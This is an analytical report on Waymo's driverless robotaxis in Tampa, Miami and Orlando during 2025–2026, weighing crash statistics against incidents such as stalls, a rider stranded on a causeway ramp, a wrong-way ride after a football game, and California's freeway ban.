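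Fatal crashes are rarer. The institute's data include 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about one for every 45 million miles. Even if Waymo's cars had 82% fewer fatal crashes per mile, they would have to drive about 330 million miles to have a good chance of showing it, which would take those hundred cars 47 years.

Waymo says it doesn't report deaths separately because it hasn't driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. At the institute's rate, human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles. Among the crashes Waymo has classified, three involved serious injury or worse, so at most three were fatal, but the difference between three and six could easily be luck.

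With numbers this small, a single unusual case can change the rate a lot. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that a man died in Dallas in August 2026 after a car hit him and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. If Waymo's comparison covered Dallas, this would presumably count as a fatal crash, even though another car hit him first.

### Mistakes that cause no crash

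The injury rate doesn't count bad driving unless someone is hurt in a crash. Claims Journal reported on a federal review of illegal school bus passes, which would add to the rate only if a car hit a child. The same applies to the Waymo that delayed an ambulance in Austin and to a wrong-way ride in Tampa after the service opened to the public.

Waymo's data only partly cover the danger of its cars stopping unexpectedly. The company says they cover it because a collision with a stopped Waymo counts like any other. But its comparison with human drivers leaves out crashes in which the Waymo isn't touched, such as when a driver swerves around a stalled Waymo and hits a cyclist. Waymo has a good reason to exclude these crashes, since police records of human crashes also leave out untouched vehicles. Still, stalling in traffic is a more typical mistake for a robotaxi than for a person, so the omission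 probably favors Waymo slightly.

Mistakes like these are much more common than injuries, so Tampa could learn from them sooner. But the city would need to know how often human drivers make the same mistakes, and nobody keeps good records of most such mistakes.

### The Santa Monica school collision

On January 23, 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. It had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school. The girl got out of a car waiting in line at a stop sign and ran into the road from behind a tall SUV. The Waymo was going 17 miles an hour in a 25-mile-an-hour zone and had left a 15-mile-an-hour school zone about 40 feet earlier. The girl had minor injuries and didn't need an ambulance. These findings are preliminary and come from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student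 Pedestrian* (2026). The crash was the second time a Waymo had made contact with a child, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*.

Waymo presented the collision as a success for its technology. Its *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked to under 6 miles an hour before hitting her. Waymo's computer model estimated that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 miles an hour. If the model is right, the difference in speed matters a great deal, because an impact at 14 miles an hour has more than five times the energy of one at 6.

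Phil Koopman, the safety researcher who criticized Waymo's handling of school buses, thinks this is the wrong comparison because the model starts when the child comes into view, and a careful driver would already have slowed down. It was drop-off time, and there were other children and a crossing guard nearby. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman wrote that a child appearing between the cars there is "not an exotic, unexpected event". He made the same point in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), saying that old drivers have much better safety records than young ones despite their slower reflexes.

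Koopman also argues that average crash rates won't win the public's trust, and that people will ask whether a good driver would have avoided each crash. I think this test is too demanding for deciding whether robotaxis should be on the road, since even a fleet that prevented hundreds of injuries would fail it in some cases. It is much more useful for finding out what needs fixing.

Leonora Camner, a Santa Monica parent and street safety advocate, said in Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Says Autonomous System Reduced Impact Speed in Santa Monica Crash* that distracted and speeding human drivers were the most persistent threat to children. She thought more Waymos could make streets safer, along with better street design. The crash rates support her view. They are also consistent with Koopman's criticism, because a car can be safer than most drivers and still go too fast past a school.

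A little more caution would probably have prevented the collision. The Waymo braked from 17 miles an hour to under 6 before it hit her. Because braking distance grows with the square of speed, a car going 15, the limit in the zone the Waymo had just left, would have stopped before reaching her with the same braking over the same distance.

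## Miami and Orlando, the Florida cities that came first

Waymo's published crash rates leave out Florida, but by the July announcement its cars had been driving in Miami without anyone at the wheel for almost eight months. They started doing the same in Orlando over the winter. The same state law covers both cities and Tampa, and the same state agencies have to deal with a robotaxi that stops on a state highway in any of the three.

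| | Miami | Orlando |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo removes the specialist | November 18, 2025 | After November 18, 2025; exact date unknown |
| First invited riders | January 22, 2026 | February 24, 2026 |
| Open to everyone | April 15, 2026 | April 15, 2026 |
| Empty driver's seat to first riders | 65 days | Less than 98 days |
| First riders to everyone | 83 days | 50 days |
| Service area at first rides | 60 square miles | 25 square miles |
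| Freeways | For some riders from April 15 | Not part of the April opening |

In Tampa, Waymo later took 43 days to go from its first invited riders to opening to everyone, so this stage got shorter with each Florida city. When Waymo started driverless operation in Miami, it said the local peculiarities it had to adjust for were "becoming fewer with every city", which could explain the trend. But Miami and Orlando opened to everyone on the same day, although Miami had had riders for a month longer. The dates would be unlikely to match if each city's results had decided them, so a company-wide schedule probably played some part.

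### Miami's first months

Waymo began testing in the Miami area in early 2025. On November 18, it removed the human specialists from a limited number of cars, which carried only employees and stayed off highways, according to Axios' *Waymo debuts driverless taxis in Miami* (2025). The cars operated across Miami-Dade County, from Doral in the west to Bal Harbour on the coast.

The first public trouble came seven weeks later. Ground News' *Waymo stops on Venetian Causeway, upsetting drivers and sparking safety concerns* (2026) reports that a Waymo stopped on one of the roads between Miami and Miami Beach during the evening commute on Monday, January 5. Miami New Times' *Robotaxi Causes Traffic Jam in Miami Beach* describes a 21-second video in which at least a dozen cars wait behind the Waymo while drivers honk and a bystander films the empty driver's seat. A woman in the video calls it "so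 dangerous". One online commenter thought the car was "still better than half the drivers in Miami". The video is too short to show how long the Waymo was stopped, and the company did not explain the stop in its reply.

Two days after the jam, county commissioner Roberto Gonzalez wrote on X that Waymo had to stop its cars "freezing in the middle of traffic" before any deployment. He could not require this, because Florida gives counties no more power over driverless cars than it gives cities. Waymo accepted its first invited riders 15 days later.

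The commission's chairman, Anthony Rodriguez, was friendlier but also attached conditions. In a statement that Waymo published with its announcement, he welcomed the company and said the county wanted Waymo's cars to meet "our high standards for safety, transparency, and accountability". He did not specify those standards or say what the county would do if Waymo did not meet them. Rachel Lamar, the local head of Mothers Against Drunk Driving, hoped that driverless cars would prevent deaths "if deployed responsibly and safely". Both statements are more guarded than the one Tampa's mayor gave Waymo, and the company deserves some credit for publishing them.

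The first service area included Brickell, Wynwood, the Design District and Coral Gables. Nearly 10,000 people had signed up, but Waymo did not disclose how many it was letting in or how many cars it had. Dahlberg (2026), in *Waymo is now taking on riders in Miami*, reported that a separate company, Moove, would run the service.

The Miami Herald's *Want to ride in a driverless vehicle?* (2026) pointed out that no government agency routinely regulates the cars. It also reported criticisms that outsiders could not verify Waymo's safety data and that the cars would have to drive billions of miles before anyone could draw reliable conclusions. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's study partly answers the first criticism, and the second holds only for deaths, which are much rarer than injuries.

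### Two test rides

An Axios reporter took a Waymo ride in Little Havana shortly before the Miami launch and called it "smooth and surprisingly human-like". When a delivery truck blocked the only lane, the car crossed the double yellow lines, passed the truck and returned to its lane. But Axios' *I tested Waymo's self-driving car ahead of Miami rideshare launch* notes that Waymo had planned the route in advance, so the ride shows what the car could do on streets the company had picked.

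*We're on our first driverless ride in Miami* (2026) describes a Waymo trip that two Miami Herald reporters took on February 25 from their office near the airport to a shopping center in Brickell. The car took 26 minutes to arrive, and the ride took another 56 because the car could not use highways. An Uber would have taken about 20 minutes and cost nearly $10 less.

On the way, the Waymo failed to merge into a left-turn lane and stopped about 30 feet short of the intersection, blocking a lane for about three minutes. Other drivers honked as they went around it, and some slowed down to film. The car had the same trouble in Brickell, and at the end of the ride it blocked traffic while the reporters got out. Seven weeks after Gonzalez demanded a fix, Waymo's cars were evidently still freezing in traffic.

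The reporters went back by Uber. Their driver nearly crashed while merging onto Interstate 95, cursed at the other drivers, and then turned into the office park too fast and drove onto the curb. The Waymo was slower and got in people's way, but the human driver came closer to crashing. Although these are only two trips, they fit the wider evidence fairly well.

Tampa's mayor said in November that automated cars would relieve congestion, and the billionaire Ken Griffin made a similar prediction at a Miami high school in February. After the ride, the reporters concluded that Waymo's cars were, for now, more likely to cause traffic than to fix it. Part of the delay came from the ban on highway driving, which Waymo also planned for its first phase in Tampa.

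Rebecca Valdes, a University of Miami student, raised a concern that hardly came up in Tampa, passengers' safety from drivers. In The Miami Hurricane's *Waymo arrives in Miami, offering a new option for transportation* (2026), she said there were many stories of uncomfortable or unsafe rides with drivers, especially for women, so a car without one could feel more secure. Crash statistics don't measure this benefit, which also depends on the car not putting its passenger at risk in other ways, such as by stopping somewhere dangerous.

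### The car on the causeway ramp

The most detailed complaint from Miami began as a Reddit post. Miami New Times' *Self-Driving Waymo Traps Rider on Miami's MacArthur Causeway* retells it and adds a statement from Waymo. The ride was on a Monday, which must have been March 2, since Hoodline's *Miami Rider Trapped 45 Minutes In Frozen Waymo On MacArthur Causeway* (2026) came out that Thursday.

The rider had ordered a Waymo at the Frost Museum of Science for a trip of under four miles to the Design District. Construction had closed Biscayne Boulevard, so the car headed for the MacArthur Causeway, a busy highway that crosses the bay to South Beach. On the ramp it reached the edge of its service area and braked hard, stopping diagonally across the road. The rider called Waymo's support staff and demanded that the car move. It went a little farther up the ramp, reached the boundary again and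 braked again.

After two transfers, support told the rider that the Florida Highway Patrol would have to take manual control. The state transportation department sent its Road Rangers, who help stranded drivers and clear lanes. The Rangers told Waymo's technicians that officers would not come to drive the car and that the Rangers could not legally drive it either. A Waymo technician eventually arrived but refused to approach the car, insisting that the state deal with it.

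The rider spent about 45 minutes on the ramp "like a sitting duck", watching several cars swerve to avoid the Waymo. A flatbed tow truck eventually took it away. The rider declined Waymo's offer of another Waymo and got a lift back to Biscayne Boulevard from a Road Ranger.

Nearly all of this depends on one person's account. Waymo acknowledged a problem, saying the event "did not meet our standard for operational excellence", but neither confirmed nor disputed the details. The Highway Patrol and the transportation department do not seem to have published their own versions, so only one witness on record describes the technician's refusal. In August, Miami New Times' *Waymo standoff blocks Miami Beach intersection* (2026) repeated the story without adding a source.

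If the account is right, everyone involved had some reason to leave the car where it was. Waymo's remote staff cannot drive its cars, and the technician may have been unwilling to walk onto a ramp with traffic. It is unclear whether a law or only their program's rules stopped the Road Rangers, though Hoodline notes that they have no law-enforcement duties.

Waymo also said in its statement that it had trained more than 1,400 first responders in Miami and Miami Beach. The training did not help because the people who came worked for the state. The day before, a city police officer in Austin had driven a stalled Waymo into a garage within 90 seconds of reaching it. The difference between 90 seconds and 45 minutes seems to have come mostly from who responded and whether they thought moving the car was up to them.

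The rider, a licensed driver, had offered to drive the car to a slower street, but Waymo refused. That was probably the right policy, though it was annoying at the time. Many people take a taxi because they have been drinking, and staff on a speaker cannot easily tell who is fit to drive.

According to Hoodline, a better suggestion in the post was a "recovery mode" for moving a car safely when a detour conflicts with the service boundary. The boundary is Waymo's own rule, and keeping to it hardly justifies blocking a highway ramp. But crossing it would have committed the car to the causeway when Waymo did not yet take riders on Miami's highways. Staying off the ramp would have been safer. Software with a detailed map should be able to tell that a ramp leads out of the service area before the car enters it, so this failure looks easier to prevent than misjudging a flood.

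By mid-April Waymo was advertising trips to Miami Beach, so that ramp may no longer be at the edge of its service area. But road works can divert a car toward the edge of any service area.

### Miami after the service opened to everyone

When Waymo opened its service to everyone in Miami and Orlando on April 15, it said it had already carried more than 150,000 people from its waiting lists there. About 60,000 of them were in Orlando, which leaves roughly 90,000 for Miami. Waymo also began taking some Miami riders on highways, and others could request access in the app. Weaver reported that Waymo suspended freeway rides in all its markets in November, which ended those trips at least for a time.

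The most common complaint was still that cars stopped for no obvious reason. On April 25, a Miami police officer pulled over a Waymo with a passenger in the back, after following it for five to seven blocks because it kept stopping in the middle of the road. The officer issued no citation. During the stop, one of Waymo's remote staff asked through the speaker, "Is everything ok?" Hoodline's *Miami Cop Pulls Over Empty Waymo Taxi While Rider Keeps Camera Rolling* (2026), the source for this account, was produced partly by AI and relies on a report by the television station KTLA. The question may have been politeness, but it also fits Waymo's description of remote assistance, in which no agent watches a particular car.

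In May another Waymo blocked the gate of a condominium complex. Hoodline's *Waymo robotaxi brings Miami condo gate to a standstill* (2026) also describes the fault behind Waymo's flooding recall more fully than most coverage did. On faster roads, the software "may allow the vehicle to slow and then drive into standing water". A car that slows has presumably detected something, so the fault may lie partly in how the software responds to the water. Waymo was still working on a permanent repair at the time. It had begun highway trips in Miami about a month before South Florida's rainy season, but there seems to be no report of a Waymo driving into floodwater in Miami or Orlando.

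In August, Miami New Times described a video of two Waymos facing each other at an intersection in Miami Beach, each apparently waiting for the other while traffic built up. One finally turned right, and people cheered. The exact date of the incident appears to be unknown.

None of these reports mentions an injury. They also cannot show how often the cars stall, because a stall becomes news mainly when somebody films it. A few videos among 90,000 riders could mean that stalls were rare, or that most drivers stuck behind one went around it without filming it.

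Miami and Miami Beach have two injury crashes on record. The July crash in Miami Beach injured a cyclist while the Waymo was standing still. On November 22, a Waymo and a police cruiser collided in Little Havana, and one person from the Waymo went to the hospital. Waymo said its car was waiting at a traffic light when another vehicle pushed the cruiser into it, according to The Machine Record's *A Waymo robotaxi and a Miami police cruiser collided in Little Havana*. The police were still investigating the cause.

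Miami residents were also wondering what to do if they were in a collision with a Waymo. Fernandez (2026) addressed this on July 19 in *Waymo's Autonomous Vehicles Flood Miami*, relaying a report in El Nuevo Herald, the city's Spanish-language daily. Waymo had a procedure for such collisions, but the legal side could be more complicated than after an ordinary crash.

### Orlando

In 2025, while people were still driving Waymo's cars around Orlando, someone who had spoken with the company told WFTV that it had "made the point that Orlando is not Miami" and expected better driving there. The station's crew watched one of the cars circle a Starbucks parking lot several times.

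The date of the first driverless trip in Orlando is unclear. In November 2025 Waymo said only that it would come "over the coming weeks". Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-13812*, a federal crash report from January, mentions a test driver, so some cars still had specialists that month.

Orlando's mayor, Buddy Dyer, took the first official ride at the launch on February 24. He called the ride smooth and was confident that the cars would carry residents safely, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Waymo launches driverless ride service in Orlando*. In Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026), he said the city had worked with the company for several months and described the service as another way for residents to "safely move about the area". Unlike the county chairman in Miami, he attached no conditions to his support.

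Waymo's Orlando service area grew from 25 square miles in February, according to WDBO's *Waymo's robotaxis now being dispatched in 10 major U.S. markets*, to 60 square miles by April, according to ClickOrlando's *Waymo expands driverless ride-hailing to all Orlando riders* (2026). The larger area includes downtown and the tourist district. ClickOrlando's subheading mistakenly gives it as a "60-mile radius", which would cover more than 11,000 square miles.

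No videos like Miami's seem to have come out of Orlando, and no official there appears to have asked Waymo to fix anything. Orlando may have had fewer stalls, perhaps because it has no long causeways where one stopped car can hold up everyone. Visitors may also be less likely than residents to complain to a local newspaper. A ClickOrlando reporter rode a Waymo from Icon Park to SeaWorld, through the middle of the tourist district, but nobody seems to have studied how the cars cope with holiday crowds or affect traffic there.

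Orlando does have a useful set of crash reports. Platform Aeronaut, a website that republishes companies' reports to NHTSA, has at least eight from the city between December 2025 and June 2026. In seven of them, the Waymo was stopped or moving at no more than 2 miles an hour:

- A heavy truck reversed toward a Waymo waiting behind it in traffic, and the Waymo sounded its horn (Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-13508*, December).
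- A test driver switched a waiting Waymo to manual control, and it began to roll back. The collision involved a pickup truck (January).
- A Waymo making a right turn stopped for a school bus at 7:40 in the morning and was then in a collision with a passenger car (Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-13976*, February).
- Two others had stopped in lines of traffic, one at a red light (Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-14201*, February) and one late in the evening (Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-14717*, April).
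- A passenger car and a stopped Waymo with no driver collided at 11:01 p.m. A truck towed the Waymo away, and Orlando police investigated (Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), filed in April).
- A van crossed the double yellow line on a curve, and the Waymo braked and moved to the right (Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-15468*, June).

In the eighth, in March, a branch broke off a tree above the road and a braking Waymo hit it at 9 miles an hour, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-14441*.

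Seven of the reports list no injuries, and the June report lists the severity as unknown. Waymo wrote the descriptions, so they give the company's side, but a car's speed is hard to misstate when sensors have recorded it. Waymo's own car seems to have caused the crash only in the January case, when a person was in control. Nobody can calculate a crash rate from these reports without knowing how many miles Waymo drove in Orlando.

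The day after the launch, ClickOrlando's *Waymo is operating self-driving cars in Orlando* (2026) argued that "the technology has arrived ahead of the policy", because insurers are used to judging the risk of a human driver. This is only partly right, because Florida had decided in 2019 how much insurance a robotaxi needs, although the courts had still not settled who is to blame when one hurts somebody.

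### What Tampa heard about it

Nobody in the Tampa coverage before or during July 2026 appears to have cited the stranded car in Miami or any other incident there or in Orlando. Instead, travelers at the airport talked about California and Austin, the council chairman talked about Los Angeles, and the Tampa Bay Times wrote about San Francisco and Austin in its summer guide.

Tampa's public radio station, WUSF, carried the Associated Press report on the Orlando launch. The report said Waymo had recently trained Tampa Fire Rescue and "Hillsborough County Rescue". The second is presumably the county's fire and rescue service, so at least some crews who work outside the city limits took part. The report does not mention the Highway Patrol or the Road Rangers, who also work on the interstates around Tampa.

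The omission matters because Waymo's representative told Hillsborough's planning board on May 5, two months after the incident on the ramp, that police could move a stopped car themselves and that the company had staff at all hours who could get one off the road. By the rider's account, the police in Miami did not come and the technician would not touch the car. The surviving account of the meeting does not record anyone asking about this.

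The Miami car was not supposed to carry riders on highways, but it ended up on a ramp because the street it needed was closed. Waymo would also keep off Tampa's interstates at first, which might have reassured board members, but Interstate 275 and the Selmon Expressway both have ramps close to downtown, in the middle of the area where Waymo planned to start.

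## Tampa after the public could ride

Waymo let the first members of the public into its Tampa cars on Tuesday, September 1, 2026, just under eight weeks after it announced that the specialists would leave. It opened in San Diego and Denver the same day. Waymo wrote that tens of thousands of people had signed up in each city and that it would admit them gradually. Tampa's public radio station told people that they could now schedule rides in the app (Lisciandrello, 2026, *The Waymo driverless taxi service is now in Tampa*), but at first only those with an invitation could do so.

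In its announcement, Waymo said it had spent months checking how its cars performed on local streets, but it gave no results from Tampa. Instead, it cited its figure of 94% fewer serious-injury crashes, which comes entirely from other cities.

### Where the cars would go

The first service area covered nearly 50 square miles, according to FOX 13 News' *Waymo driverless robotaxi service launches in Tampa*. That was the middle of the range Waymo's representative had given the county's planning board in May. The area included Hyde Park, Ybor City, the Water Street and Channel districts near the waterfront, and Westshore, a business district beside the airport. Riders could also reach the Buccaneers' football stadium, the Lightning's hockey arena and the ballpark where the New York Yankees hold spring training.

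Tampa has about 114 square miles of land, so Waymo was serving less than half of it. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Invites Riders in 3 New Cities! Now In 14* (2026) acknowledged that critics often complain when Waymo says it has opened in a city but covers only part of it. The critics are right that this makes the service less useful. But a small area is probably an advantage for safety at the start, because the company can learn fewer streets more thoroughly.

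The most obvious gap in Waymo's service was Tampa International Airport. Waymo was still negotiating with the airport in August, and Waymo's October announcement mentions only San Antonio's airport, so it probably still didn't serve Tampa's then. Waymo had also planned to avoid interstates at first. A rider going from Westshore to downtown would have to take a road with traffic lights, such as Kennedy Boulevard, while an Uber could take Interstate 275.

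The choice of places also affects safety. People drink in Ybor City and at football games, so some of these rides may replace drunk driving. But crowds leaving a stadium also create some of a city's most unusual traffic.

### What the first riders thought

Tansel Yucelen, the University of South Florida engineer who had called the region a test bed in December, told FOX 13 News that the launch was important for the whole country. He said companies were moving beyond tests and starting to carry the public with nobody driving. He was right about passengers, but other people in Tampa had, without being asked, been sharing the streets with cars with nobody in the driver's seat since the summer.

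Paula Sofia Gomez, president of the Hispanic Professional Women's Association of Tampa Bay, found her ride smooth. She had been nervous, but she kept talking to a friend and "the nervousness went down a little bit". Scott Young, who chairs the board of Lighthouse for the Blind & Low Vision, called his ride "absolutely awesome" and "very safe". He was impressed by how the car changed lanes and what it avoided.

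Both riders lead community organizations, and Waymo says it works closely with such groups before a launch, so they may not be typical riders. Their comments are good evidence that a Waymo can feel comfortable but, like the council chairman's 45 minutes in Los Angeles, provide little evidence about crashes.

Young made a stronger argument in October, when Waymo quoted him in its announcement. He said transportation was the biggest barrier to his clients' independence because many of them lose their sight as adults and then have to rely on relatives or friends to get around. Without a Waymo, someone in that position may have to stay at home, and comparing the cars with human drivers doesn't measure the value of the ride. Laura Streed of AARP Florida, which represents older people, similarly recommended the cars to those who "don't want to drive anymore". Robotaxis could also improve safety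 if someone with failing eyesight gives up driving sooner because they are available.

In a statement Waymo published in September, Mayor Jane Castor welcomed the launch as an "effective – and exciting" way to get around and said it would give people more options. Her earlier statements had promised fewer crashes, less congestion or safer transportation, but she mentioned none of these in September.

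FOX 13 News included a section on the safety debate, but its examples were fireworks in San Francisco, flooded roads in Atlanta and school buses in Austin. It quoted no critic from Tampa, which at that point had no well-known incident of its own.

### The wrong-way ride

That changed on October 13, when the public radio station WUSF published *University of Tampa students recall a Waymo ride gone wrong* (Brisk, 2026). It reported that a Waymo had driven into oncoming traffic after a Buccaneers game, apparently near the team's home, Raymond James Stadium. The summary describes the passengers as confused and frustrated and mentions no collision or injury. The story's picture shows a shirtless man looking at his phone as the car carrying him heads into the traffic.

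The ride almost certainly took place within the previous six weeks, since only Alphabet employees could use the cars before September 1. In the Tampa Bay Times' summer guide, Gomez had listed driverless cars going against traffic among embarrassing incidents in other cities. The same thing had now happened in Tampa, with local students in the car.

Driving on the wrong side of the road is more serious than most of what had happened in Miami. A stalled Waymo mainly holds people up, and drivers can usually see it and go around, but a car on the wrong side puts its own passengers at risk of a head-on collision unless everyone coming the other way notices in time.

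Passengers in a driverless car on the wrong side of the road can only call support or ask the car to pull over, because Waymo forbids them to sit in the driver's seat. A specialist in that seat could have taken the wheel at once. A call takes time, and pulling over may mean crossing the oncoming lanes again or stopping in front of traffic.

One possible cause is traffic control around the stadium. After a big game, police commonly close streets, wave cars through red lights and reverse some lanes. A car that follows its map instead of the cones and officers could easily end up facing the wrong way. Police in Austin had complained for years that driverless cars struggled with traffic directed by hand. This explanation is only a guess, and the car could just as well have misread an ordinary junction.

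What Waymo should do depends on the cause. If game-day traffic was to blame, the problem could come back at every home game and large concert, but Waymo could take the simple precaution of keeping its cars a few blocks from the stadium until the crowd has gone and letting people walk to them. If the car got an ordinary road wrong, the same mistake could happen on a quiet day in Hyde Park, and closing the area around the stadium would not help much.

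One wrong-way ride is not enough to calculate a rate, but it is more informative than one smooth ride. Suppose Tampa's invited riders took 50,000 rides in those six weeks, which may well be an overestimate. If Waymos drove into oncoming traffic only once in a million rides, the chance of it happening at least once in Tampa would have been about 5%. So either Tampa was unlucky or the mistake is more common than that, at least around stadiums. People drive the wrong way too, often when drunk, but nobody has a good count of how often they do it without crashing.

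Local news does not seem to have reported another Waymo incident in Tampa by early December. That is mildly reassuring about serious crashes, which reporters would probably hear of, but much less so about minor ones. Orlando's minor collisions appeared in companies' reports to NHTSA but got little other attention, and Tampa may have had similar ones. A wrong-way ride that ends without a crash may leave no official record, so the public may learn of it only if a passenger tells a reporter.

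### The opening to everyone

On October 14, the day after WUSF's report, Waymo opened its Tampa service to anyone with the app. In September, FOX 13 News had expected the company to keep adding riders over "the next few months", so the public got access sooner than expected.

Waymo opened San Antonio and San Diego to everyone on the same day and had presumably chosen the date well before the story came out, though the timing looks bad. Its announcement does not mention the wrong-way ride. The company may have found and fixed the fault by then, and if so, it missed a good chance to tell its new customers.

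Waymo wrote that it had already welcomed "hundreds of thousands of riders" in the three cities. It did not give Tampa's share, and San Antonio had opened to riders earlier, so the number is little help in judging how much experience the cars had in Tampa.

Denver was not on the list, although it had admitted its first riders on the same day as Tampa and San Diego. Waymo did not explain the omission, which suggests that the company's schedule varies somewhat between cities and that something about a particular city can delay the last step. In Tampa, a single bad ride near a football stadium did not delay it.

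### California's freeway ban

Four weeks later, on November 11, the California Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo to keep its cars off the state's freeways. The Tampa radio station 102.5 The Bone carried an ABC News report about the order on its website, *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026).

The department found "an imminent hazard to public safety" because Waymo's cars kept driving into active construction zones. It described two recent incidents. In one, three Waymos entered a construction zone on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, while people were working there. In the other, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to get past highway patrol cars that were setting up a blockade.

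Waymo replied that neither incident had caused a collision or an injury, but that would be little comfort to a road worker who had to watch three cars drive into the closure. The three cars also show a weakness in the industry's favorite argument, that its cars learn from one another. One inattentive person might have driven into the closure, but cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake one after another.

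The department's most damaging remark was that the Highway 101 incident happened "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions". Waymo had paused freeway driving in several cities in May to improve how its cars handled construction, and by July it had recalled nearly 3,900 cars over the same problem. Its first fix also had not stopped its cars from improperly passing school buses. Waymo can change its software much faster than a carmaker can replace a part, but these two cases are a reason to wait for results before concluding that a change worked.

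To return to California's freeways, Waymo has to show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. Weaver reported on November 18 that Waymo had also stopped freeway driving in its other markets. California could not have ordered this, so Waymo deserves some credit, though it would have had difficulty explaining why cars that were too dangerous for a freeway in San Francisco were safe on one in Miami.

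### What the November events meant for Tampa

The suspension of freeway rides probably didn't affect riders in Tampa. Waymo had planned to start there on surface streets only, neither of its launch announcements offered freeway trips, and 102.5 The Bone reported that rides on surface streets would continue everywhere. The suspension mattered more in Miami, where some riders had been using highways since April.

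Whether Waymo's cars use the interstate may matter more in the next stage. Waymo was already testing in Pinellas County by early September and hoped to reach St. Petersburg, according to FOX 13 News. The most direct route there from Tampa is Interstate 275, which crosses the bay on a bridge several miles long. Waymo could avoid the interstate by serving St. Petersburg as a separate zone, but then commuters couldn't ride across the bay.

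The faults behind the ban can also occur on surface streets, where Tampa has construction and police closures. A mistake at 30 miles an hour is less dangerous than one at 65, so California had a sensible reason to leave surface streets out of its ban. But someone repairing a water main in Tampa needs the cars to recognize a row of cones as much as a road crew in Burlingame does.

If Tampa's cars began doing this, Florida would find it harder to respond as California did. California requires companies to have permits for driverless cars and can restrict them, but Florida has no such permit to suspend.

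Waymo had also issued two safety recalls by November 30, one of which still had no fix, according to Carscoops's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). A recall applies to particular cars or software wherever they drive, so it can affect a city that a freeway suspension does not. Whether either recall affected Tampa depends on which versions it covered, since the city's fleet includes the newer Ojai and, at least at first, the older Jaguar. Cars can stay on the road during a recall that has no fix yet. Waymo kept carrying passengers after its flooding recall earlier in the year while it worked on a permanent repair.
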